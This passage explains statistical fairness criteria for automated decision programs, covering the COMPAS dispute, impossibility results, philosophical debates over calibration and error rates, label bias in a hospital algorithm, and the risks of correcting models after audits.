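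Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the second possibility with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. One in three experienced workers and one in ten young workers repay on time. In both age groups, the bank's program selects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so it meets both criteria but chooses no better than a lottery. The researchers recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal and professional frameworks use because it does not require outcome data.

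The harm an error does depends on what the program predicts. For a lender, a false positive is a bad loan. If the table's figures described predictions of crime, a false positive would be a harmless person rated dangerous, and harmless people in A would be 3.5 times as likely to be rated dangerous as harmless people in B.

### The COMPAS dispute

Computer scientists worked out these conflicts after a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 and does not use their race. The news site ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. Among those who were arrested again, white people were more likely than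 Black people to have received a low-risk rating.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from the same county shows that both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. The error rates were unequal at both the cut-off ProPublica used and a higher one that some critics preferred.

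Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result about three conditions: scores are calibrated, people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who do not reoffend. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem also applies to human judges who assign risk scores, not only to software.

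Because of this result, a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence that a calibrated program has a fault its developer could fix. The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average punishment of harmless people differs between two groups by that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the rates were 30% in A and 8.6% in the other group, and the penalty were ten months, harmless people in A would serve about two months longer on average. The theorem also doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because the base rates depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who offends, and a court could decide that calibrated scores do not justify detaining harmless Black defendants more often.

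### Bias preserving and bias transforming criteria

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness criterion bias preserving if a perfect predictor would always satisfy it, and bias transforming otherwise. A perfect predictor here is one that reproduces without error the recorded labels it learned from, such as past hiring decisions. Calibration and error-rate parity are bias preserving, and demographic parity is bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues class 13 of the 20 criteria listed in a 2018 review as bias preserving.

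The name reflects what happens when the labels are unfair. Suppose the lorry firm in Case 2 trains a program on its decisions, and the program copies them perfectly. The program makes no errors when measured against the firm's records, so it satisfies calibration and error-rate parity. If the managers passed over licensed drivers because they belonged to B, the program does the same.

Choosing a better label helps only partly. The firm could train the program to predict who passes probation, but people may fail probation because colleagues are hostile to them, and the firm has no probation results for people it never hired. Labels also often stand in for what the user wants to know. For example, a program may predict arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. Wachter and colleagues therefore argue that a developer should decide whether the inequality in the labels is acceptable before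 using a bias preserving criterion. They prefer bias transforming criteria for decisions about people, but warn that these can also do harm. A bank that ignored income to achieve demographic parity could lend to people who cannot repay, and the resulting bankruptcies would leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

The classification partly matches the distinction between detective and reparative uses. Checking error rates against trusted records is a detective use, because it tests whether the program adds an inequality of its own. People who demand equal approval rates despite unequal base rates want a distribution that differs from the one in the records, often with a reparative aim.

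The match does not hold for conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who share a relevant characteristic. Wachter and colleagues class it as bias transforming, because a perfect copy of past decisions can violate it. But an investigator would detect a problem with the program trained on Case 2 by comparing the hiring rates of licence holders, which are 50% in A and 33% in B. The criterion is also a poor target for someone who wants to reduce the inequality in licences, because it holds licences constant. An investigator who used calibration or error-rate parity would miss the discrimination if they took the managers' decisions as the truth.

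The difference arises because Wachter and colleagues classify formulas, while "detective" and "reparative" describe how people use them. For example, regulators who compare selection rates to decide which firms to investigate use a bias-transforming criterion for a detective purpose. Wachter and colleagues say that the choice of metric matters less for diagnosis and investigation than for making decisions.

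### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues proposed a way to summarise conditional comparisons in one number, conditional demographic disparity, and refer for the details to their earlier paper *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). The calculation begins with demographic disparity, for which AIF360, a software toolkit for auditing models, uses this formula:

DD = B's share of all rejections − B's share of all acceptances

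A positive result means that B makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted, and zero means demographic parity. Using both shares guards against an error that *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* describes. A company that rejected similar proportions of several groups could look fair if we examined only the rejections, even if everyone it hired was a white man.

To make the measure conditional, the investigator divides people into subgroups by a conditioning variable, calculates DD in each, and takes an average weighted by size. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a guide to Amazon's machine-learning software, gives the formula as follows, where nᵢ is the number of people in subgroup i and n is the total:

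CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ

In the licence example, the subgroups are people with and without a lorry licence.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's share of all rejections | 85 of 155 (55%) | 90 of 160 (56%) |
| B's share of all hires | 15 of 45 (33%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Demographic disparity | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Demographic disparity among licence holders | 0 | 0.15 |
| Conditional demographic disparity | 0 | 0.07 |

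The firm hired nobody without a licence, so B's share of hires in that subgroup is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The table lists the subgroup's disparity as zero because the firm treated everyone in it alike. Software that recorded B's share of hires as 0% would report a large disparity where there was none.

In Case 2, the average falls to 0.07 because only 90 of the 200 applicants hold licences. If another 200 people without licences applied and the firm turned them all away, the average would fall to 0.03, even though the firm treated licence holders as before. The figures for different subgroups can also cancel out if a firm favours A in one depot and B in another. An investigator therefore needs the figure for each subgroup as well as the average.

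For Case 1, the measure is 0.22 without a conditioning variable and 0 with one. As with the selection-rate ratios, 0 is the right figure for judging how the firm chose among qualified drivers, but 0.22 is better if the job does not need a licence or if the aim is to help more people in B obtain one. The data and the arithmetic are the same each time, so choosing between the figures requires judging which differences between applicants the firm may act on, and whether the question is about the firm's conduct or the wider inequality.

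Many conditioning variables are harder to judge than a lorry licence. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online guide, gives the example of women who earn less than men partly because they work fewer hours. Equalising their incomes would mean paying women more per hour. But if women work fewer hours because they do most of the caring at home, conditioning on hours leaves that inequality out of the result. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers may deliberately choose variables that make their systems look good. They want developers to publish their choice of variables, along with summary statistics, so that others can challenge it.

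*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* argues that courts and regulators should make the final decision, because only they have the democratic legitimacy to settle questions such as which groups to compare and how large a disparity is too large. It recommends using statistics as an early warning system, so that developers can check for potential discrimination before it occurs and judges have consistent evidence.

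### Whether fairness requires calibration

Some philosophers think that one of the statistical criteria is a requirement of fairness. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that only calibration is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the argument for calibration is that without it, the same score is different evidence about members of different groups, and giving people such scores treats them differently because of their group.

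Hedden's case against the other criteria rests on a thought experiment, which Fleisher describes. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to Room A or Room B. In Room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In Room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. A program uses the label as each person's score and predicts heads for scores above 50%.

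The procedure seems perfectly fair, and the expected base rate is 50% in both rooms. But the expected false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the expected false negative rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. The program also predicts heads for 60% of the people in Room A and 50% of those in Room B. It satisfies only the calibration criterion. The error rates are averages, and they differ because Room B has more people near the cut-off. Outcome tests are misleading for the same reason, since they also rely on averages.

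Some critics object that the coins' labels give each coin's real chances, whereas a program trained on data predicts what people will do from what similar people have done. Fleisher answers that the example still works if the labels are based on the past behaviour of coins from the same factory run. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness. It does not show that they involve no unfairness in a court, where people were not assigned to their groups at random.

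Other objections concern calibration itself. The philosopher Benjamin Eva gives the example of a bank that scores applicants only by postcode to avoid lending to Black people. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of applicants in the North district would repay and 60% in the South, whatever their group. Group A has 80 applicants in the North and 20 in the South, while group B has 20 in the North and 80 in the South. A score based on district is calibrated, but a bank that lends only in the North turns away 48 of the 66 reliable borrowers in B and 12 of the 84 in A. Comparing error rates reveals this disparity, which a check of calibration would miss. The example shows that a calibrated system can be unfair. Hedden can accept this, because calibration can be necessary for fairness without being sufficient.

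Lily Hu's objection bears more directly on Hedden's argument. A score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group those people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. Hu concludes that a calibrated score can still mean different things for people in different groups. A defender of calibration would then have to explain why calibration matters for some groups and not others, and would have to base that explanation on a view about injustice rather than on the idea of evidence.

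Philosophers who favour error rates often start from a different idea of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King think that a decision-maker should care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. Their test depends on what the developers could have done, which the statistical formulas don't include.

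### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher uses counterexamples to each criterion to argue that the criteria are evidence of fairness, not definitions of it. In one, a city is deciding which houses to treat for lead paint. Treatment is cheap compared with the danger to children, so the city gives every house the highest risk score. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead than white homeowners' houses with the same score, so calibration fails. But every house is treated, and nobody has a reasonable complaint. A defender of calibration could reply that the city has in effect stopped estimating risk and chosen to treat everyone.

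In another example, from the philosopher Clinton Castro, a court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants whom a program rates likely to commit violence. Men have a higher false positive rate, as Black defendants did with COMPAS, but here a false positive leads to an offer of free help. Fleisher also describes a case of affirmative action in which Black applicants with a given score are less likely to graduate than white applicants with the same score. That example will persuade only readers who already think affirmative action can be fair, an assumption Fleisher acknowledges is controversial.

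On the evidence account, violating a criterion can be a reason to suspect unfairness, but other facts can defeat that reason. They may show that the violation was never evidence of unfairness in this case. For example, if a credit score is meant to help consumers judge their own ability to repay, a fair score should be calibrated. Because repayment rates differ between groups, a calibrated score will have different false positive rates for those groups, and this difference is no reason to suspect unfairness.

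Stronger evidence can also outweigh weaker evidence. Fleisher thinks this happened with COMPAS. Its calibrated scores are some evidence of fairness, but its unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness, because the people misclassified may lose their liberty. Fleisher also sees the unequal base rates behind those error rates as evidence of unjust policing and unequal economic opportunities.

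Some defenders of calibration agree that unequal error rates can reveal injustice in society, but distinguish that injustice from bias in the algorithm. Fleisher rejects this distinction, arguing that whether a system is unfair depends on the society in which people use it. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a developer can remove a fault in a program but cannot change policing or economic opportunity by editing it.

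Fleisher also explains why forcing a program to meet a criterion may achieve nothing. A developer could equalise COMPAS's false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores until enough harmless white people were classed as high risk, but this would leave Black defendants no better off. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence of unfairness and leaves the unfairness in place. Changing the program is more promising when biased training data cause new harm, since the developer can then remove the cause.

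A rival view, contextualism, holds that each criterion is a requirement of fairness in some settings. Its supporters might say that a school giving cash to pupils at risk of dropping out must have equal error rates for Black and white pupils. Fleisher replies that there are exceptions even within such a setting. If the school gave the money to every pupil, nobody would have grounds for complaint. If contextualism is right, an auditor who has found the proper criterion for a setting can treat a violation as proof of unfairness, whereas on Fleisher's view the auditor still has to look for an innocent explanation.

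### Assumptions about the data

People who agree about what fairness is may still choose different criteria because they disagree about how the data became unequal. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes what a decision-maker wants to know, such as whether someone will commit a crime, from what the data record, such as whether the police arrest that person. It describes two assumptions, or worldviews. The first, "What You See Is What You Get", is that the records are accurate. The second, "We're All Equal", is that the groups do not differ in the property that matters, so any recorded difference comes from how people collected the data.

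*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2021) works out which criterion suits each assumption. In the paper, a model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups is larger in its predictions than in the property that matters. A good criterion should rule out amplification without ruling out a perfectly accurate model.

If the groups really are equal, a perfect model satisfies demographic parity, because it makes positive predictions at equal rates. If the records are accurate, a perfect model satisfies equalized odds. Problems arise when someone uses a criterion with the wrong assumption. Suppose 45% of each group reoffends, but the police patrol A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so the records show new arrests for 60% of A and 30% of B. A program that perfectly predicts arrests satisfies equalized odds, but its positive prediction rates differ by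 30 percentage points even though the groups reoffend at the same rate.

In the opposite case, demographic parity reduces accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if a model satisfies demographic parity, its average accuracy across two groups is at most 1 minus half the real gap between them. In the loan example, where the gap is 30 points, the limit is 85%. The bank could reach it by approving 45 people in each group, but it would then refuse 15 people in A who would repay and lend to 15 in B who would not. They mention predicting the physical strength of men and women as a task where demographic parity could make a model useless.

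Calibration does worse than equalized odds by this standard. Suppose everyone in group A has a 51% chance of repaying, everyone in group B has a 49% chance, and the scores are accurate. A lender with a cut-off of 50% approves all of A and none of B, so a two-point difference in the chance of repaying becomes a 100-point difference in approval rates. This example doesn't refute Hedden's defence of calibration, which concerns the scores and not what the lender does with them. But the lender's decisions are what affect applicants, so someone who audits only the scores can miss most of the disparity.

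Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so Yeom and Tschantz add intermediate ones that allow the data to be biased to a chosen degree. An investigator usually cannot determine that degree from the records, because they do not contain the property that matters. Other evidence is needed, for example about how police choose where to patrol.

Yeom and Tschantz intend their analysis for diagnosis. They offer no method for removing amplification, which they think would treat the symptom and leave the cause. They also accept that amplifying a disparity in favour of an oppressed group can be fair when it is done to correct a historical wrong. Some reparative aims do not fit the framework. Adequate representation, for example, is a property of a whole workforce or profession, so a program cannot predict it for an individual applicant.

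### When unequal causes call for equal rates

The assumption that all groups are equal can mean that they are born with equal potential or that they now have equal abilities. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) draw this distinction in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They attribute differences in ability that arise from people's circumstances and choices to "life's bias". Measurement bias arises later, when records misrepresent those abilities.

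Lending can involve both measurement bias and life's bias. Women may have worse credit records than men because lenders gave men more time to repay, which is measurement bias. Or women may find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents, which is life's bias. Under Friedler and colleagues' original assumption, only measurement bias would be a reason for demographic parity. But people choose neither the circumstances of their birth nor how others measure them, so it seems natural to extend the rule to life's bias.

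Not all of life's bias is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues consider parents who improve their children's test scores by reading to them at bedtime. Some philosophers see no injustice in the resulting inequality, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. So the most plausible version of the rule requires demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and a difference between them results from measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias. In the lorry example, the rule would apply if both groups were equally capable of learning to drive and driving schools had turned B away.

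Hertweck and colleagues reject even this version. In their first counterexample, every child has the same inborn risk of a painful and often fatal disorder, but pollution during pregnancy raises it. Discrimination has left mothers in one group, the greens, too poor to move away from chemical factories, so their children have the disorder more often than children in the other group, the oranges. A therapy given during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines. A program predicts perfectly which children will need the therapy.

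Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 green children and 5 of every 1,000 orange children would have the disorder. The cause of the difference is plainly unjust, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. Doctors could equalize the rates only by withholding the therapy from green children who need it, giving it to orange children who do not, or both. Any of these changes would harm some children without helping any others. Every child does best under the perfect predictor, so none has a claim against it, even though it recommends therapy four times as often for green children.

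One might object that the therapy is unusual because it is bad for people who don't need it, whereas almost everyone who applies for a job wants it. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many other decisions also distribute things that are bad for some people. A place at a university that is too demanding can harm a student, and parole can harm a prisoner who reoffends and returns to prison with a longer record. The counterexample shows that the rule is not universal, but it does not settle whether the rule holds for goods that benefit everyone who receives them. The pollution is also still unjust. A health authority could use the fourfold difference in diagnoses as a reparative measure and try to reduce it by cleaning up the air, while doctors continued to treat exactly the children who needed treatment.

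In their second counterexample, equal rates seem fair although nobody has acted unjustly. A flood hits a city and its suburbs, and a program decides where to send rescue drones. Most orange people live in the city and most green people in the suburbs, because each group mildly and innocently prefers to live near its own members. A drone is more likely to save someone where more people live, so a program that maximises lives saved sends most drones to the city. An orange person is then ten times as likely to be rescued as a green one.

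Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone in the flood needs rescue equally and that nobody deserves a lower chance of rescue because they live in a suburb. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the therapy example, since sending drones to the suburbs means that more people drown overall. They would accept a compromise in which the program saves fewer people than it could but brings the two groups' chances of rescue closer together.

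## Correcting an algorithm after an audit

When an audit finds a gap between groups, the developer has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on and, if so, what to change. A large gap in a small sample may be due to chance. If the gap is real, it can come from a faulty label, poor data, an unnecessary input or existing social inequality, and each of these needs a different repair.

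### How strong the evidence is

Suppose a lending program approves 82% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 78% of those in group B, a gap of 4 percentage points in true positive rates. If the audit covered 100 reliable borrowers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +15 points. Even if the program treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap of at least 4 points in either direction nearly half the time. With 10,000 reliable borrowers in each group, the interval narrows to between 2.9 and 5.1 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

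Only people who would repay count towards these totals, so if 30% of B's applicants would repay, an auditor needs about 333 applicants from B to get 100 who count.

Auditing software can report such a gap and its confidence interval, but not whether a developer should act on it. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a decision rule called Statistical Actionability. The rule uses the observed gap, the estimated probability that the true gap exceeds a size worth acting on, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the subgroup. The organisation sets how much evidence it requires based on the cost of a repair, the harm a delay could do, and how easily it could reverse the change. The rule then recommends mitigating the gap, collecting more data, monitoring the system, or taking no action.

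The lending example shows why the rule needs several inputs. Suppose a gap matters if it exceeds 2 points in either direction. With 100 reliable borrowers per group and no other information, the probability of such a gap is about 78%, but this includes a 14% probability that the program favours B by more than 2 points. The wide interval and the small number of cases are reasons to collect more data before deciding whom to help.

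Fan and Wang tested the rule in simulations, where they knew which biases were real. A simpler rule based only on the observed gap raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of the real biases. Their rule reduced these figures to 3.7% and 4.8%. It also lowered the average penalty per decision by 19.2%, from 1.195 to 0.966, on a scale that penalises a missed bias more than a false alarm. The penalty fell much less than the error rates, presumably because monitoring and collecting data are penalised too.

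Fan and Wang also applied the new rule to 38 audits of standard data sets. The simpler rule recommended mitigation in 32 of them. The new rule recommended mitigation in 8, collecting more data in 20 of the others, and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows which of the 38 gaps should be corrected, so Fan and Wang resampled each data set many times to see which recommendations stayed the same. They stress that a stable recommendation is not necessarily morally or legally correct.

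The rule can also be too cautious. In a simulation where real bias was very rare, the calibrated version's losses were 54.5% higher than those of the best possible rule, because it required evidence that accumulated slowly. Delay can do harm if, for example, a hospital's program misses sick patients in the meantime. For rare but serious problems, the researchers suggest pooling data from several sources, deliberately sampling more of the affected group, or acting as a precaution.

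### Faulty labels

If a program predicts the wrong thing, more data will not reveal the problem. Label bias arises when the outcome a program learns to predict, called its label, differs systematically from what the user wants to know. The best-known case is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial program that helps American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

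The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, 58% more than white patients' 1.2, yet their care cost only 12% more. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

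Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the difference in health between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is a measure of the fault's effect, and a particular repair might raise the share by more or less.

The problem with the program appears only when an auditor compares its scores with patients' health. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a study of a tool for finding such faults, notes that models in this case predict costs equally well for Black and white patients.

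The most direct repair is to train the program on a better label. The same study compared three candidates (total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions) and found that its tool could identify the least biased from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected program that was fairer and more accurate. This repair does not require trading accuracy for fairness, because the old program was accurate only about costs.

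A new label can also be flawed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that people with poor access to care also receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnosed illnesses may still understate their needs. Correcting the algorithm also does not improve access to care, which would require a programme outside the software.

When no better label exists, developers can give some records more weight in training, or adjust the calculation of errors to allow for different rates of mislabelling in each group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) explains that these methods depend on strong assumptions about how the bias entered the labels. If a firm assumes that managers underrated women by ten points when the true figure was five, its adjustment will overrate them.

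### Unrepresentative data

A program can have a sound label and still work badly for one group because it learned mostly from another, or because its inputs are less informative for that group. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* gives the example of a disease that presents differently in men and women, so that a set of health indicators identifies it well in women but poorly in men. Repairing the program means collecting more records from the group it serves badly, or finding measurements that work for that group.

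More records help only if the measurements are sound. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) mentions pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in minority ethnic patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and so delayed their treatment. A million more readings from the same devices would not have removed the error. Similarly, more billing records would only have helped the program Obermeyer studied to predict costs more precisely.

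### Unnecessary features

Developers often give a program all the information they have, assuming it will ignore whatever doesn't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can backfire when the label is faulty. Its main example is a program that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

Suppose the police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. If one person from each neighbourhood has four past arrests, the first has probably committed about 8 offences and the second about 16. If people with such records tend to move halfway back towards an average of 12, we would expect 10 further offences and 5 arrests for the first person, and 14 further offences but only 3.5 arrests for the second. A program that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests therefore rates the first person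 as the greater risk, although that person will probably commit fewer offences. If it ignored the neighbourhood, it would rate the two equally, which would still be wrong but less so.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose that, among people who are alike in the other recorded respects, a feature goes with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. If the program's prediction also rises or falls in a straight line with that feature, leaving it out improves predictions of crime. Developers can measure the link with arrests, but they usually have to make an assumption about the link with crime. When the researchers applied their method to 25,918 felony cases from an American county, they had to simulate who would reoffend. If people in heavily policed neighbourhoods committed many more offences than others with the same record, removing neighbourhood from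 the program would make its predictions worse.

### Accurate predictions of an unequal world

A program with a good label, good data and relevant inputs may still approve people in group B at a lower rate because a smaller share of them would repay. In that case, the program has no fault to correct. A bank that still wants to narrow the gap can use group-specific thresholds or constrained training, but it is then using approval rates as a reparative measure.

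Group-specific thresholds are different cut-offs for different groups. In constrained training, the developer trains the program to meet the target, for example by making its predictions as accurate as possible while keeping the groups' approval rates within 2 percentage points of each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite research in which several methods of enforcing demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals, so the choice of target may matter more than the choice of method.

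A cut-off reflects a judgement about how serious each kind of mistake is. If correct decisions cause no loss and the scores are calibrated, the best cut-off is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative. A bank that loses four times as much from a bad loan as from turning away a good borrower should therefore lend to people with at least a 4/(4 + 1) = 80% chance of repaying. If it used a cut-off of 75% for group B, it would be treating a bad loan to someone in B as only three times as serious as turning away a good borrower.

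Suppose this bank has 1,000 applicants from each group, with the same mix of risks as in the earlier example of outcome tests. In group A, 700 have a 95% chance of repaying, 200 an 85% chance and 100 a 75% chance. In group B, the numbers are 200, 500 and 300. The bank earns one unit from each repaid loan and loses four from each default. The table compares a single cut-off of 80% with three ways of equalising approval rates.

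| | Single cut-off | Approve 70% of each group | Approve 80% of each group | Approve 90% of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to A | 900 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
| Loans to B | 700 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
| Repaid | 1,450 | 1,280 | 1,440 | 1,600 |
| Defaults | 150 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| Bank's profit | 850 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

If the bank has money for only 1,600 loans, it must approve 80% of each group. It then refuses 100 people in A with an 85% chance of repaying and lends to 100 people in B with a 75% chance, drawing lots in each group among people with the same score. Of the 100 in A, 85 would have repaid. Of the 100 in B, 75 repay and 25 default, which may leave those 25 worse off than if the bank had refused them. The bank's profit falls by 50 units.

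Setting a different threshold for each group can also correct bias. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* describes a hiring program trained on appraisal scores that managers have lowered by about the same amount for every member of one group. If the managers took off five points, a pass mark five points lower for that group holds everyone to the same real standard. This works only if the bias is fairly uniform. If a quarter of the group lost 20 points and the rest lost none, the average loss would still be five, but the lower pass mark would do too little for those who lost points and give the rest of the group an advantage.

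Legal questions aside, the main objection to group-specific adjustments is that they stop the same score or verdict from meaning the same thing for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies with an example about hiring. Past sexism has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified for a job, compared with only 20 of 500 female applicants. A committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It deems 194 men and 66 women qualified, but 84% of those men are actually qualified, compared with only 27% of those women.

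The committee's verdict is therefore much weaker evidence about a woman than about a man. Yet an audit that changed only the applicants' names would find no bias, and few people would say the committee was unfair to men. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that fairness does not require calibration, and that we should be open in principle to adjusting risk scores such as those of COMPAS to equalise false positive rates. The example weakens the argument that losing calibration is enough to make such adjustments unfair, but it does not establish that they are fair, because the committee applies one standard to everybody.

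### Harm to the intended beneficiaries

A developer can meet a fairness target without helping the people it was meant to help. Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that an employer can satisfy demographic parity by selecting the same share of applicants from two groups, even if it chooses carefully in one group and at random in the other. Qualified people in the second group then have no better chance than unqualified ones.

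*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* describes a medical case in which the harm is more serious. A disease is equally common in two groups, A and B, but it more often causes no symptoms in A, so doctors find fewer cases there. The preventive treatment has severe side effects. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each group have the disease, and the best available method identifies all 100 in B but only 50 in A. To equalise treatment rates, doctors would have to treat another 50 people in A without knowing which of the remaining 950 were ill. On average, about 3 of the 50 would have the disease, and the other 47 would suffer the side effects without benefit.

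Enforcing equalized odds causes a different problem when a program is less accurate for one group. Changing the cut-off for that group trades one kind of error for another, but it does not make the program better at telling sick people from healthy ones. To equalise both error rates, the developer may have to make the program worse for the other group, for example by deciding some of that group's cases at random. Two patients with identical records could then receive different treatment for no medical reason.

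### Levelling down

Levelling down means making one group worse off without benefiting another. The bank in the table would do this if it approved 70% of each group. It would refuse 200 people in A whom it had previously accepted, 170 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in B would gain a loan. Approving 70% of each group satisfies demographic parity as well as approving 90% does. In this example the bank's profit is also the same at both rates, so it has no financial reason to prefer the higher one.

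Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it identifies 90% of future cases among white patients and 70% among Black patients. The developer first reclassifies some borderline Black patients as high risk. This raises the detection rate for Black patients to 80% but leads to some unnecessary scans, and raising it further would cause too many false alarms. The developer could still close the gap by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk until their detection rate also fell to 80%. The program would then miss another 100 cases for every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without finding any more cases among Black patients.

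Developers rarely choose this deliberately. It happens because they usually ask the software for the most accurate program that satisfies the fairness criterion. Predictions about borderline cases are the least certain, so changing them reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore often to change predictions for borderline cases in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

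Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, on income and credit data. In each case, the method narrowed the gap between men and women partly by lowering the rate of the group that had been doing better. Some of these losses may have been necessary to help the other group. But the toolkits' standard reports give only the difference between the groups, so a user would not notice that one group's rate had fallen.

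Levelling down can sometimes be justified. When a lawsuit tried to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the state's law. This temporarily made opposite-sex couples worse off, but it put pressure on the state to treat everyone equally. Taking an advantage away from one group can also be necessary when groups share a fixed resource, such as a college's sports budget. Neither justification fits the cancer program, because a correct prediction for a white patient takes nothing away from a Black patient.

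### Corrections aimed at the wrong group

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that predict which college students will fail to finish their courses, so that advisers can offer help early. Colleges often buy these programs from companies that do not let them change the underlying model, so they can only adjust its predictions. The researchers built a replica of such a program from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario and tested six methods of adjustment. In the paper, a positive prediction means that a student is predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts.

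Before any adjustment, the program predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. The researchers implemented two of the methods so that they treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, so both methods favoured them and widened the gap from about 16 percentage points to between 20 and 21. One of the methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of struggling international students whom the program missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

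The researchers then set both methods to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success. One narrowed the gap to 8.6 points but raised the share of struggling domestic students that the program missed from 43.8% to 49.9%. The other changed no predictions, because the researchers' version could correct only in favour of a minority.

McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate of predicted success does not establish that a group is disadvantaged. If being flagged as at risk mainly stigmatises students, the program treats domestic students worse because it flags them more often. If being flagged mainly brings useful help, struggling international students are worse off because the program was already missing more of them before any adjustment. Nobody can determine from the statistics which effect matters more, so someone has to make that judgement before choosing the direction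 of a correction.

A third method nearly eliminated a gap in true positive rates between men and women by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling students the program missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while students' problems persist or get worse.

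Some of the apparent improvements were also tiny. One method raised the true positive rate for students whose gender was unknown from 66.7% to 72.2%. The test data contained only 42 such students, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded, so the improvement amounted to one student. Among the 24 who did not succeed, the number the program missed rose from 7 to 10.

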